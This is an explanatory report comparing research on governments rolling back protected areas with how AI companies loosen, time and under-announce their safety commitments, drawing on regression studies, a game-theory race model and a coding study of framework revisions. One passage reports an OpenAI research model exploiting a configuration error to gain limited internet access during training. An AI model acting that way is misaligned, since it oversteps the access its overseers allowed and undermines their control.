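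The estimate for this group is large but less reliable than it looks. One statistical check found that the reduced and matched areas had followed similar trends beforehand, but a joint test reported with a second method rejected the assumption of similar trends. Some of the increase might therefore have happened anyway. The direction of the estimate is still consistent with the argument that removing a working protection does the most damage.

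Earlier studies are also divided. Golden Kroner and colleagues cite research showing that downsizing and degazettement accelerated forest loss in Peru and peninsular Malaysia. A study of the Brazilian Amazon by Pack and colleagues found no such effect, but its follow-up after each change averaged at most two years, according to InfoAmazonia's *Brazil is scaling back its protected area network* (2016). New dams accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the enacted events in that study, and Pack suspected that the clearing would begin only once construction was under way.

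Keles, Pfaff and Mascia followed the forest for longer, but for no more than six years. They also did not measure effects outside the parks, where removing protection might encourage people to clear land in the hope that the government would later make it legal. Even in a place like Roraima, where ending protection did no visible harm at first, keeping the park might have discouraged someone from building a road there twenty years later.

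## Political turnover and the rollback of protected areas

A park's distance from the nearest road may help explain why a government cuts one park and keeps another. But that distance rarely changes much from year to year, so it can't explain why the government tries to cut a park in a particular year. Elections might explain the timing, because they can change who has power over a park while the land and its resources stay the same.

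### Elections and rollbacks in the United States

*Politics driving efforts to reduce biodiversity conservation in the United States* (Le Velly, Delacote and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on federal protected areas from 2001 to 2018. American parties disagree sharply about conservation. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress on their environmental votes. From 2000 to 2020, House Republicans averaged 12 per cent and House Democrats 85 per cent.

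Each House member represents one district and faces re-election every two years. The researchers divided the protected land into 1,413 units along district boundaries, including boundaries that moved during the period, so they knew who represented each unit in every year. They matched the units with 1,094 rollback events from PADDDtracker, of which 861 were only proposals and 233 took legal effect.

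For each unit and year, they recorded whether at least one event had occurred. The answer was yes in 779 of 25,434 cases, or 3.1 per cent. With the notation simplified, their model is:

Yᵢₜ = α + βDᵢₜ + γSᵢₜ + δ₁Hₜ + δ₂Nₜ + φXᵢₜ + θWₜ + uᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here i stands for the unit of land and t for the year. The other symbols are:

- Y is 1 if anyone proposed or enacted a rollback in that unit and year, and 0 otherwise;
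- D is 1 if the district's House member is a Republican;
- S is 1 if at least one of the state's two senators is a Republican;
- H and N are 1 in years when Republicans have a majority in the House and the Senate respectively;
- X covers the size of the local economy and the share of it that comes from farming, mining, oil and gas;
- W marks the presidential term;
- u is a fixed effect for each unit, α is a constant and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

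The fixed effect controls for everything about a unit that stays the same, such as its terrain, its distance from a city or its voters' usual leaning. In effect, the researchers compared each unit with itself before and after its representatives changed. The coefficient β is the change in the yearly probability of an event when a district switches from a Democrat to a Republican and the other listed factors stay constant.

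They estimated β at 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0. If 1,000 units switched, about 26 more would face an event each year, a large increase from the average of 31. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 4.6 points. A Republican majority in the House raised the probability of an event by 4.2 points, and one in the Senate raised it by 3.5. The party of a state's senators made no clear difference.

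A second method followed units through the years before and after a switch. The probability of an event jumped soon after a Republican took the seat and then declined. The researchers found no significant difference in the three years before the switch, which makes it less likely that an existing trend in those districts explains the result.

### What the estimates can support

Le Velly and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. The table shows the main estimates and three of the alternatives, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

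| Republican control of | Main estimate | Controlling for each year | Without 2011 | Proposals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The district's House seat | 2.6 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.9) | 1.2 (0.5) | 2.0 (0.9) |
| At least one of the state's Senate seats | 1.1 (1.1) | 0.8 (1.0) | 1.2 (0.7) | 1.0 (1.1) |
| The House majority | 4.2 (0.8) | No estimate possible | −5.1 (0.9) | 6.0 (0.8) |
| The Senate majority | 3.5 (1.1) | No estimate possible | 8.1 (1.4) | −0.1 (0.9) |

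About 95 per cent of the events came from decisions that affected more than one protected area. The largest cluster was in 2011, mostly from a proposal to allow infrastructure on land within 100 miles of the US border. Leaving out that year cut the effect of a district's own representative by more than half, although it remained statistically significant. Controlling for each year, to remove anything that affected the whole country at once, also roughly halved the effect and left it significant only at the lenient 15 per cent level. This check offers weak support for the result, although the researchers describe it as confirmation.

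The estimates for national majorities are much less reliable. The House changed hands only twice during the period, in 2007 and 2011, and Republicans took it back in the same year as the border proposal. If 2011 is excluded, a Republican House majority appears to reduce rollbacks. The results for majorities also look more precise than they are, because the standard errors allow for similarities among units in the same state, but a single bill in Washington can affect many states in the same year.

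The estimated Senate effect disappears when the researchers either count only proposals or exclude events that allow subsistence uses such as gathering plants. Most of the subsistence events came from the National Park Service's 2016 rule on plant gathering by Native American tribes. Republicans had a Senate majority that year, but the Park Service made the rule under President Obama. The main Senate estimate therefore seems to reflect the date of one decision unrelated to Senate control.

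That rule also explains why the study provides better evidence about proposals than about enactments. Of the 233 enacted events, 222 were for subsistence and only 11 were for any other purpose. Most of the proposals were for infrastructure, and another 94 were for mining, oil or gas. A new representative can introduce a bill within weeks, but passing it into law requires both chambers and usually the president. Under Obama, Republicans in Congress proposed many rollbacks that never passed, so parks don't necessarily lose much protection in a year with many attempts.

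Changes in public opinion could also produce the pattern. If a mine closes, for example, local voters may become both more likely to elect a Republican and more eager to open a nearby park to industry. The controls for the local economy only partly address this. Researchers often deal with this problem by studying very close elections, where chance partly determines the winner. Le Velly and colleagues tried this with races decided by less than five points, found nothing significant, and suggested that hidden factors might be influencing their results. But their test measured whether the effect in close races differed from the effect in other races. The estimated effect was 1.1 points larger in close races, with a standard error of 2.3, so there were too few close races to tell whether the effects differed.

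In another check, they used a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes and included only the 450 units that had at least one event. The effect of the district's representative was no longer clear. The evidence supports a local effect on proposals, probably closer to one or two percentage points than to 2.6. It comes from one country whose two main parties disagree unusually strongly about conservation, so it may not apply where the main parties hold similar views.

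### Bears Ears and Grand Staircase-Escalante

The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets presidents create national monuments on federal land by proclamation, without waiting for Congress. Two monuments in southern Utah have shrunk and grown with changes of president. The areas in the table come from two 2026 White House documents, *Modifying the Bears Ears National Monument* and *Modifying the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument*, and an Associated Press report by Brown and Peters (2026), *Trump reduces size of two national monuments by 90%*.

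| Date | President | Grand Staircase-Escalante (acres) | Bears Ears (acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | Created with 1.7 million | |
| December 2016 | Obama, Democrat | | Created with 1.35 million |
| December 2017 | Trump, Republican | Cut from 1.87 million to about 1 million | Cut to about 213,000 |
| October 2021 | Biden, Democrat | Restored to 1.87 million | Restored to 1.36 million |
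| July 2026 | Trump, Republican | Cut to 181,541 | Cut to 121,096 |

The latest cuts reduced the two monuments from about 13,000 square kilometres to 1,200. Trump argued that the Act allows only the smallest area compatible with protecting objects of historic or scientific interest, and that Biden had used it to protect ordinary scenery. He also wrote that the Bears Ears region contains uranium, copper and other minerals that the country should not have to import. In the Bears Ears proclamation, he also relaxed some rules on the land that remained in the monument. He disbanded a commission through which tribes advised on the monument's management, and he told officials to plan for as much public access as possible.

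The acreage overstates the immediate loss of protection, because other laws still protect some of the excluded land. More than 800,000 acres of Grand Staircase were also Wilderness Study Areas, which the government must keep suitable for Congress to designate as wilderness. But after sixty days, the proclamations opened excluded land to new mining claims where other laws allowed them. According to KSL's *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante*, environmental groups have told the court that people have already filed some claims. A later president could restore the boundaries, but might have to respect any valid claims made in the meantime.

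The smaller boundaries remain in effect for now, but the courts have not settled whether a president may shrink a monument. Tribes and environmental groups sued over the 2017 cuts, and the court suspended those cases when Biden restored the land. In October 2026 Judge Tanya Chutkan reopened them and ordered the administration to give 48 hours' notice before any work that disturbs the ground. Five tribes filed two more lawsuits on 18 November, arguing that only Congress can revoke a monument (Abourezk, 2026, *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments*). Utah has challenged Biden's restoration, and a federal appeals court revived its case in June (Winslow, 2026, *Court revives lawsuit challenging decision to expand Utah national monuments*).

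The July cuts followed a failed attempt in Congress. In March, Celeste Maloy, a Republican who represents part of Utah, introduced a resolution to cancel Grand Staircase's management plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Republican Moves to Repeal Biden-Era Monument Plan* (2026). The effort collapsed a few weeks before Trump signed the proclamations, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Strip Protections from National Monuments After Congress Refused*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing over Bears Ears. A change of president mattered more here than a change of local representative would have, because the president did not need a majority in Congress.

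The history of these two monuments includes reversals in both directions, but it is weak evidence about Republican presidents in general, because Trump made both rounds of cuts. George W. Bush, also a Republican, served two terms after Clinton created Grand Staircase, and the White House's history of the monument mentions no cut under him. But Davina Smith-Idjesa, who co-chairs a coalition of tribes that campaigns for Bears Ears, told the Associated Press that tribal leaders had expected the latest reduction since Trump's re-election.

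### Where governments place protection

Politics can also influence which land gains protection. In *Playing Politics with Environmental Protection*, Mangonnet, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) studied this in the Brazilian Amazon for the years 1997 to 2012. They reasoned that a president gets about as much credit for protecting forest in one ecologically important place as in another, while local loggers, ranchers and miners bear most of the cost. A president who has decided to protect more forest therefore has a reason to put the new protected areas in municipalities with opposition mayors.

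The researchers divided the land into grid cells and kept those within 25 kilometres of a municipal border where only one of the two mayors was allied with the president. Land on either side of such a border is usually similar, so a sudden difference in protection there is more likely to come from politics than from soil or distance to market.

Cells with a mayor allied with the president were 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points less likely to gain protection, 26 to 32 per cent below the average rate. The gap appeared mainly in places with high economic potential where the president's support was already secure. New protected areas had no detectable effect on votes but were associated with lower soybean production and fewer mining leases. The researchers conclude that presidents were sparing their allies' business supporters, though they cannot tell whether presidents were rewarding allies or punishing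 opponents.

The presidents in this period came from two rival parties, both of which were expanding protection. This kind of favouritism doesn't require either party to be hostile to conservation, unlike the most obvious explanation for the American results. The favouritism also makes it harder to compare parks by opportunity cost. A park may be on profitable land because its mayor had little influence when the president chose the site, and the next election could give that mayor an ally in the capital.

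Dawson, Haass and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethnic Politics of Nature Protection*, compared land in Africa over time as ethnic groups entered or left national government. They found that governments created fewer protected areas in the home regions of groups that shared power, except where large animals could attract tourists. Existing protected areas in those regions were also more likely to have their legal protection rolled back. In Uganda, the governing party promised the Benet people before elections that it would remove protection from land they had lost to a national park.

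### What turnover adds to opportunity cost

Opportunity cost helps explain which protected areas people want to open, and political turnover helps explain when they try. Clinton created Grand Staircase partly to prevent coal mining there, so the monument was likely to be contested from the start. The coal was still there each time Trump cut the monument and when Biden restored it. Trump argued in 2026 that the country's need for domestic minerals had grown since 2017, but a growing need would not explain why Biden restored the land in between.

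A rollback is more likely to succeed if few people have to agree to it. When Congress finally approved drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. *Deforestation* (Costa, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on forest policy, recommends designing protections to withstand political turnover. Requiring a legislature's consent is one way to do this, but it does not always work. In Brazil, only Congress is supposed to reduce a protected area, yet President Rousseff cut several by executive order in 2012 to make room for hydroelectric dams. Unless the courts rule otherwise, a new president can undo an American national monument as easily as Trump undid Biden's order on AI.

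## Whether the same pressures act on AI safety commitments

Research on protected areas suggests three predictions about AI safety commitments. Governments are more likely to cut back a park when protecting it costs someone a lot of money, so companies will probably loosen a commitment when it is about to stop them doing something profitable. Parks that have already lost forest are easier to give up, so companies will probably be quick to drop promises they already ignore. In the United States, attempts to cut back parks rose after some elections, so changes to AI commitments will probably cluster around events that shift costs or power, such as a launch, a rival's release, a funding round or a change of government.

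Researchers tested the corresponding predictions about parks on hundreds of areas, but the evidence for AI consists mostly of dated documents and a few insiders' accounts.

### Commitments that are about to bind

A conditional commitment costs a company almost nothing at first. For example, a promise to pause when a model comes close to helping someone build a weapon has no opportunity cost while models are far from that point. The cost rises as models improve, much as the cost of protecting a remote forest rises when a road approaches and makes the land more valuable.

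Anthropic's revisions fit this pattern best. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released the first model under that standard. It dropped its broader pause commitment in February 2026, when its models were passing most of the quick biology tests and the company could no longer easily rule out the dangerous capability. OpenAI did not change its text, but announced a narrower reading of it in the safety report for the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

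Companies kept other commitments even when they became burdensome. Anthropic applied the rest of the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and it later delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen safeguards. Companies have also weakened commitments that were easy to keep, as Microsoft did when it halved how often it promised to discuss improvements to its framework.

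Some cases therefore support the prediction, but nobody has tested it. Keles and colleagues were able to compare parks in Brazil that faced cuts with those that did not. The equivalent for AI would be to list every commitment in force on a given date, judge how close each was to constraining a product, and check whether companies weakened the closer ones more often. Without such a test, the cases above could mislead, because critics read safety policies most closely when a major model is about to be released.

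A new law can also make commitments binding. SB 53 gave safety frameworks legal force, which made it riskier for companies to publish detailed ones. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, but Gallagher, a critic of the companies who writes for the Midas Project, considers Anthropic's compliance framework much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI has since split its policies in a similar way, so both companies now keep some of their promises in documents that the law may not require them to follow.

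### Insiders' accounts

Holden Karnofsky's remark about the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities is the closest thing to first-hand evidence of why Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Gallagher, the pressure arose because the old policy could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building.

On this account, the pressure affected the tests of the models before it affected the written policy. A strict rule gives a company a reason to conclude that its model is not dangerous, and a looser rule weakens that reason. Anthropic's weaker policy might therefore produce more honest findings about what its models can do, even though the company would have to do less in response to them. The park studies offer no close parallel, because the rules of a national park don't depend on a similar finding by the government.

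Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Both explanations place some of the responsibility on other companies, which is more comfortable for Anthropic than saying that it wanted the revenue. But Karnofsky also conceded that the policy had strained the company's own judgement, and Anthropic gains little from that admission.

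Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024, writing in a passage Gallagher quotes that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for them will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. In their view, even a company founded to pursue safety would have to act like a profit maximiser to keep that support.

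Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment nineteen months later, which fits the prediction. But the company kept many other commitments and added new ones. The word "inconvenient" is also too vague to identify in advance which commitments a company will drop. The prediction set no deadline either, so it could hardly have been proven wrong.

### Promises that companies already ignore

xAI released a model that exceeded its honesty limit in August 2025 and removed the limit ten months later. Anthropic ran a round of tests three days late and then lengthened the interval between rounds. In both cases the lapse came before the revision, as the park studies would suggest.

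Google's ban on weapons work is a less clear example. Google adopted the ban in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that the company was already turning back towards national security work in 2021, when it joined Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Google dismissed employees who protested against that contract. By the time it deleted the ban in February 2025, fewer people may have believed in it, and some of those most likely to object had left. But Wildeford does not show that Nimbus broke the ban, so Google may have become less committed to the ban without ignoring it.

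The missed Seoul deadlines count against the prediction. Four signatories had published no safety framework by late 2025, yet none of them needed the pledge to be amended. An illegal settler in a park can still face eviction, so they have a reason to seek a change in the law even if nobody has enforced it for years. A company that ignores an unenforceable pledge faces no such threat and can leave the text as it is. If this explanation is right, we should see companies start deleting neglected promises once a law makes them enforceable. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell.

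### Launches, funding and elections

Several changes came close to an event that might explain them:

| Change | Event | Timing of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Google drops its ban on weapons work, 4 February 2025 | President Trump takes office | 15 days after |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, 14 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 | 8 days before |
| xAI stops guaranteeing outside red-teaming, August 2025 | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 | About a week before |
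| Anthropic issues a separate framework for SB 53, 19 December 2025 | SB 53 takes effect | 13 days before |

These cases are easy to find because they fit the pattern, and some would occur by chance. Suppose a company releases a notable model every 60 days and edits its policy on random dates. If an edit counts as close to a launch when it falls within two weeks before or after, 29 of every 60 days qualify, so almost half of the edits would look suspicious. To show a link, researchers would need to find a clearly higher share. Nobody has tested this for launches, or tested whether companies revise their policies after a rival's release, although several companies have written clauses that would allow such revisions.

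Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of funding. The company raised $65 billion in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, Quartz reported, and revised its policy four times between April and July. But some of those revisions made the policy stricter, including the one that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Anthropic then raised $81 billion in a record stock market listing on 19 November, and eleven days later disclosed that it was delaying its next model. A company worried about investors might well wait until after a listing to announce a costly delay, but one example isn't enough to tell whether that was the motive or the timing was a coincidence.

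A change of government has had its clearest effect on government rules. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, much as he later shrank two national monuments that Biden had restored. But rules can also be weakened without a change of government. Governor Polis signed both Colorado's 2024 Act and the weaker law that replaced it, and Governor Hochul signed both versions of New York's RAISE Act. The best evidence that a change of government also affects company policies is Google's decision on weapons. Wildeford notes that Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, both of which existed before the election.

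### A model of when pledges hold

Kaplan's complaint about unilateral commitments describes a familiar problem in game theory. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models it as a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The developers share a small market income in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

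In the formulas below, B is the prize, W is the number of rounds a careful developer needs, b is the market income per round and c is the cost of precautions. A careless developer moves s times as fast and has a probability r of disaster. The example uses one of the paper's settings, with B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and r = 0.6.

| This developer | Its rival | Average payoff per round | Example |
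|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Careful | Careless | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Careless | Careful | (1 − r) × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | 61 |
| Careless | Careless | (1 − r) × [sB/2W + b/2] | 31 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a developer earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. But if both are careless they earn 31 each, compared with 51 each if both take precautions.

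The dilemma exists only when the risk, r, is within a certain range. When the prize is much larger than the other amounts, two careful developers do better than two careless ones if r is above 1 − 1/s. But careful behaviour spreads by itself, as developers copy whoever is doing well, only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, those limits are 33 and 78 per cent. When r is between the two limits, developers would all gain from taking precautions but tend to abandon them.

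Han and colleagues then let developers sign a pledge before the race. The pledge applies only if both sign, and a developer who refuses can be careless without being punished. A signatory who breaks the pledge loses speed, and a rival who punishes the breach also loses some. In the simulations, the most successful strategy at the lower end of the dilemma range was to sign, keep the pledge if the other side also signed, and punish a breach. When punishing slowed the rival as much as the offender, some developers who signed and cheated survived. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results, but a weaker penalty was less effective. The researchers conclude that voluntary pledges need enforcement by rivals or an institution.

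The White House and Seoul pledges had no penalty, so the model would predict cheating. SB 53 has one, but its maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly deter a company that Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion. A company can also rewrite its own framework, whereas a signatory in the model cannot change the pledge during the race. Anthropic's original pause commitment applied whether or not anyone else made one, so the company risked the payoff of 0.6. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay if every leading competitor can contain the risk. This is closer to the successful strategy, but it includes no way to punish a rival that cheats.

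The model's main weakness is its treatment of harm. In a disaster, the careless developer loses its winnings and nobody else loses anything, so with these settings a 30 per cent chance of disaster is worth taking in the model. Han and colleagues warn against over-regulation partly on that basis. If the disaster were an engineered pandemic, the public would bear most of the loss, and precautions would be worthwhile at a far lower probability. The model also assumes that developers can see a breach. Its results still apply when more companies join, except that the range in which careful behaviour spreads by itself disappears as their number grows.

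### Revision as learning

A company may have a better reason than profit for loosening a rule shortly before the rule would restrict it. Safety frameworks describe capabilities that did not exist when they were written, and a company learns most about a threshold as its models approach it. Even an unbiased company would make many of its revisions at the last minute, so we can't tell from timing alone whether a company changed a rule because of what it learned or because it was under pressure.

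The direction of the changes might help show whether companies are correcting mistakes or responding to commercial pressure. If they were only correcting mistakes, they should find that some thresholds were too lax and tighten them. Most of the changes Zhu counted loosened commitments instead, but the first versions may have been deliberately cautious, in which case honest corrections would mostly loosen them too. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, which commercial pressure alone doesn't explain.

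The stated reasons are another clue. In February 2026, Anthropic said its biology tests had become inconclusive, based on its experience with recent models. By contrast, its reasons for excluding more insiders from the ASL-3 standard did not depend on testing Claude Opus 4, so it could have made that change months earlier, when outsiders would have had more than eight days to object.

### The pauses of late 2026

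Competition can also push companies towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this the "Race to the Top". He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then took more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices for safety and sometimes does not. One of the sacrifices Amodei has cited is holding back the Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.

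In September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI responded by halting training of its strongest models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had already paused some training in August. On 23 October OpenAI announced that training had resumed and said it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

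Anthropic acted without an incident of its own to respond to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay would be longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company also paused general releases of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens already moved.

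Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The nonprofit METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic would achieve as much in half a year as it previously did in forty weeks, even if all progress stopped for six weeks of that half year. Anthropic may lose some of its lead, but the delay would not slow development to its earlier pace.

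Investors did not punish Anthropic for the decision. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, which is some evidence against Hermle and Leicht's claim that investors will not tolerate restraint. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that there were unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have been responding to those.

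Most of these steps are single decisions rather than commitments. OpenAI paused training after something went wrong and decided for itself when to resume. It made no promise during the pause that would require it to stop again after a similar incident next year. Anthropic will decide whether its progress by January is good enough. Amodei describes the company's actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

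A few commitments come closer to being rules. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. The rule specifies what triggers the wait, how long it lasts and what is forbidden during it, so outsiders could in principle check it. But the wait is an experiment, and it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests writing into law. OpenAI wrote in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

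Both companies have also asked for limits that would apply to their rivals. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such limits would address the problem Kaplan described, but only if companies could detect cheating. Anthropic argued in June that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever kept going during a pause "could inherit the lead".

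### Where the comparison fails

In the bargaining model of protected areas, a development agency wants the land and an environment agency resists. An AI company, by contrast, makes the safety promise, profits from weakening it and usually decides whether to weaken it. People who want the promise kept can make it harder to weaken, but few of them can veto a change. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's closest equivalent to an environment agency, because it has a formal say on some questions.

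AI also changes much faster than a park does. Biden could restore a monument four years after Trump cut it and still protect most of the same canyons. If a company suspends a testing rule for six months, it may release a whole generation of models in that time, and restoring the rule won't undo those releases. Faster change also gives companies more legitimate reasons to revise their commitments. A park boundary drawn in 1996 can still make sense in 2026, but a biology test from 2023 may no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Frequent revision is therefore weaker evidence of trouble in AI than in conservation.

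The shortage of cases is harder to overcome. Le Velly and colleagues had 25,434 yearly observations of protected land, and their results still depended heavily on one proposal in 2011. A dozen AI companies observed for three years would provide 36 yearly observations. Companies also change many commitments in one revision, so those changes are no more independent than the changes one bill makes to fifty parks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has the same problem. It compares six systems of AI governance, including companies' voluntary commitments. The systems for the most capable models tended to have the weakest institutions, but Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether one caused the other.

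Comparing commitments within a single revision would avoid part of this problem. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, for example, changed some commitments that were close to constraining the company and others that were not, on the same day and under the same leaders. If companies consistently weakened the commitments that were close to constraining them more often than the others, differences between companies or years could not explain the pattern, although what the companies had learned still might.

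## Measuring the changes that companies do not announce

To compare the commitments within a single revision, a researcher first needs a list of what changed, and the company's own account may leave out a good deal. Zhu's study, published in September 2026, measures how much companies leave out. Earlier assessments, such as the one by Stelling and colleagues, mainly scored frameworks as they stood on one date, which can't show how openly companies revise them.

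Zhu collected 43 texts of safety frameworks from twelve companies. Excluding nine replaced files, such as Meta's version 1.1, and three Korean-language texts from Naver leaves 31 distinct versions. Five companies had published only one version, and the other seven had made 19 revisions in total. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve of these revisions. xAI made four of the twelve and explained none of them, so the main results come from the other eight, made by six companies.

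### How the measure works

Zhu listed every commitment in the older version, then looked in the newer one for the passage on the same subject. Zhu coded each old commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. "Relocated" means that the commitment survives only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments with no predecessor and coded them as added. If a company had strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. The comparisons produced 710 entries, with a commitment counted once for each revision it went through.

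A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording and renumbering don't count.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If they would, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or a recognisable group that includes it, but leaves out what happened to it, the change is partly announced. Otherwise the change is silent. Remarks that employees make in a personal capacity don't count as part of the account.

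There are two versions of the silent revision rate, because people may disagree about whether a partial announcement is good enough:

Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0 contained 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The loosening of the pause commitment was announced. The end of the old rules on when to run a full round of tests was only partly announced, because Anthropic gave the new schedule for its Risk Reports but never mentioned dropping the old trigger. The removal of its list of capabilities for further investigation was silent. The rates are:

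Strict rate = (31 + 27) ÷ 86 = 0.67

Lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31

Some of these decisions are close. Anthropic did not mention in its announcement that it had dropped its promise to delete model weights it could not protect. It wrote only that the new policy "aims to adopt more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first coded the change as partly announced, then recoded it as announced after deciding that this sentence indicated the direction of the whole group of changes. Someone who read only the announcement would know that Anthropic had relaxed some promises, but would be unlikely to guess this one. So even the strict rate may miss some changes that most readers would not notice.

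### How much the companies left out

Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight revisions that came with an account of what had changed. The share that went unannounced was 64 per cent under the strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 30 per cent under the lenient rate, which does not. About a third of the changes were partly announced, often because a company named a group of rules without saying what had happened to each one.

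| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
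| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Microsoft has the highest rate, but it made only 21 changes, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its strict rate runs from 65 to 95 per cent. Naver's figures are also uncertain because Zhu compared its new framework with a short English summary of the old one, so some commitments that look new may not be. Google DeepMind's account of its April 2026 revision was much more complete than its account seven months earlier.

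xAI has no rate at all, because Zhu calculates one only where a company published an account. This flatters the industry. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43. The pooled figures also leave out five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline. Zhu gives those a rate of zero, on the grounds that a redline shows every change.

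The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before California's SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it. The law requires companies to justify material updates, which gave some reason to hope the rate would fall, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

### Whether companies are quieter about weakenings

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) were weakenings, including removals and relocations. This share does not depend on any one company, since leaving out each in turn gives between 67 and 78 per cent. The rule for mixed changes also makes little difference, since excluding them gives 70 per cent. Companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. A count can't show whether these additions made up for what was lost, so it doesn't establish that the frameworks became weaker overall.

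Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, which counts a change as silent unless it was fully announced, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings (an odds ratio of 2.12). This is the study's most troubling result, because someone who relied on the companies' accounts would get too favourable a picture.

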